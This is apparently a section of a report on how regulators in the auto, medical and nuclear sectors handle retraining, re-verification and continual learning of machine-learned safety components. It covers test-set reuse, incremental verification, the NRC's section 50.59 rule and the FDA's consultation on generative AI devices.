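UN Regulation 156, which governs software updates to cars in Europe, requires the maker to run an audited update process and record which software version belongs to which approval. In the United States, Tesla recalled 362,758 cars in February 2023 because their driver assistance could behave dangerously at junctions, and repaired them with an over-the-air update. Such updates can fix a whole fleet within days, but they can spread a new mistake just as quickly. A company can limit the damage by releasing the update to a small share of cars first. Ten thousand cars driven for an hour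 a day provide 10,000 hours of driving data daily, enough to detect a rise in hard braking but not in deaths.

European medical law has begun to move towards the American approach. The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification but exempts changes that the provider defined in advance. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the definition must be. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* reports that the cost of reassessment often leads makers to sell a model that never changes. The reform would introduce change plans, but these would help only with changes that the maker can foresee when it applies.

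### Evidence that survives retraining

If a component is retrained but its function stays the same, the hazard analysis, the operating conditions and the requirement on the component remain valid. Retraining invalidates the measured failure rate, but measuring it again takes less work than the first time because recorded inputs can be reused.

If the team has kept the 180,000 images from the runway-sign detector's 15,000 test approaches, it can run a retrained network on all of them in five hours at ten images a second. New approaches would take another 30,000 flight hours. The team can reuse the images because the detector's alert does not affect what the camera sees during the approach. If a network steers the vehicle, a different steering command would have led to different images, so the team needs a simulator or new driving to test a retrained version.

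Testing both versions on the same cases also requires less data. With two separate groups of 83 patients, the standard error in the Fibresolve calculation would have been 7.7 points instead of 2.7, and the lower limit would have been −9.0, which barely passes. Matching the precision of the paired test would have required groups about eight times as large.

Each reuse makes a test set slightly less reliable, because developers learn which versions pass. Recht and colleagues tested for this effect in 2019 by building a new test set for ImageNet, which had been used for years to compare models. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models ranked in nearly the same order. The researchers attributed the drop mainly to slightly harder images, not to overuse of the old set. An old test set therefore seems adequate for checking whether a new version is better than the last one, but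 not for estimating its absolute failure rate. Estimating that rate requires some fresh cases at every update.

When a network is altered slightly, part of its old proof can be reused, because the new proof usually needs similar case splits. In *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, Ugare and colleagues (2023) saved the splits from the old proof and started the new one from them. This made verification 3.8 times faster on average for the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks and 2.4 times faster for small image classifiers. The gain depends on the change being small, such as storing the weights with fewer bits. The old splits may help little after full retraining.

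### Nuclear power

In September 2024, the nuclear regulators of the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada published a joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. It sets no requirements, and none of the three had nuclear rules written specifically for AI. The regulators agree that existing principles of safety engineering still apply, and that scrutiny should increase with the system's autonomy and the consequences of its failure. They also ask developers to consider the operators who work with the system, the conventional equipment around it, and how to manage the system as its data and software change.

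The countries start from different traditions:

- The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) distinguishes four levels in its AI strategic plan, from systems that offer insight to people up to fully autonomous ones. It also commissioned a review, published in 2024, of where its existing guides might not fit AI.
- The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation sets goals and expects the operator to justify its design in a safety case. For software in safety systems, it wants evidence of a sound development process and separate, independent checks of the finished product. In 2023 it reported on a "sandbox", in which regulators and industry talked through how an operator might justify proposed uses of AI.
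- The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission likewise applies its general requirements for safety and software.

Nuclear plants use learned components mainly where people check the result or where an error would have little effect on safety. For example, they use them to search documents, sort reports of minor faults, predict which pump needs maintenance, and help inspectors read ultrasonic scans. In 2024 the Diablo Canyon plant in California began using a generative AI system to search its records. Learned heat-flux models could affect safety more directly, since they could set a power limit, but they are still in research. There appears to be no public record of a learned component deciding when to shut down a power reactor, in service or on trial.

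A learned shutdown function would be technically easier to assess than a camera system. Its inputs are a few measured quantities such as temperature and pressure, so proofs could cover the whole operating range. It also rarely has to act, and engineers can simulate the situations in which it does. Showing a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ per demand, the old British limit for software, requires 30,000 simulated demands without a failure. At ten minutes each, ten simulators would finish in three weeks. However, the simulated accidents may not resemble real ones. There is also little to gain from machine learning here, because conventional logic that compares a temperature with a limit already does the job.

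For later changes, US plants have a rule that works somewhat like a standing change plan. Under section 50.59 of the NRC's regulations, an operator may alter its plant without the NRC's prior approval unless the change meets one of eight criteria, such as more than a minimal increase in the likelihood of a malfunction. The criteria also cover calculation methods. If the safety analysis relied on a learned heat-flux model, the operator could change an element of it without approval only if the results were conservative or essentially the same. An improved model that permits more power would need approval, while one that gives a lower limit might not. This is stricter than Fibresolve's margin, which tolerates a loss.

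### Should a component keep learning in service?

All the approvals described so far concern models that people retrain and release as fixed versions. In continual learning, software updates the model during use.

The main argument for continual learning is that a fixed model loses accuracy as patients, clinical practice and scanners gradually change. Davis and colleagues (2017) followed models that predicted kidney injury in US veterans' hospitals for nine years after the models were developed. The models ranked patients by risk as well as before, but increasingly overstated the risk itself. Continual learning could also adapt a device to one hospital or one patient. The FDA has not ruled it out. Its guidance covers automatic updates and advises manufacturers to limit how far such updates may go.

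One objection to letting a device keep learning after approval is that it could diverge from the version the FDA reviewed, a concern that *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* raises. If each hospital's copy learns separately, nobody can pool the copies' failure records. An automatic test before each update would help, but passes by luck would accumulate. If a device produced a new version every day, each with exactly the highest failure rate allowed, a test with 95 per cent confidence would still pass about 18 of them a year.

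A model that learns from its own use can also learn the wrong thing. If a sepsis alarm prompts doctors to give antibiotics early and the patient never develops sepsis, the record marks the alarm as false. A model that learns from such records will gradually stop raising the alarms that worked. Correct labels also often arrive late. The reference diagnoses in the Fibresolve study drew on about a year of follow-up, so a model could not usefully learn from them every night.

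Generative AI makes the question more pressing, because a device may depend on a model that another company updates. On 18 August 2026, the FDA announced a consultation on devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026). National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that the discussion paper is not policy. The paper raises the idea of a competency assessment modelled on the training of doctors, and of monitoring that extends to the underlying model. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the agency is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for more monitoring afterwards. The recall record is a reason for caution about that exchange, since 108 of the 182 recalls in the 2025 study were still unresolved when the count ended.

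For most safety functions, planned retraining is the better choice. It can correct the kind of drift that Davis and colleagues measured, which took years to build up, and it leaves a fixed version to test. Continual learning is easier to defend where the correct answer is soon known and a mistake does little harm. For example, if a network estimates a battery's charge, the system can check the estimate whenever the battery is full. Between checks, a conventional voltage cut-off can protect the cells however the network changes.
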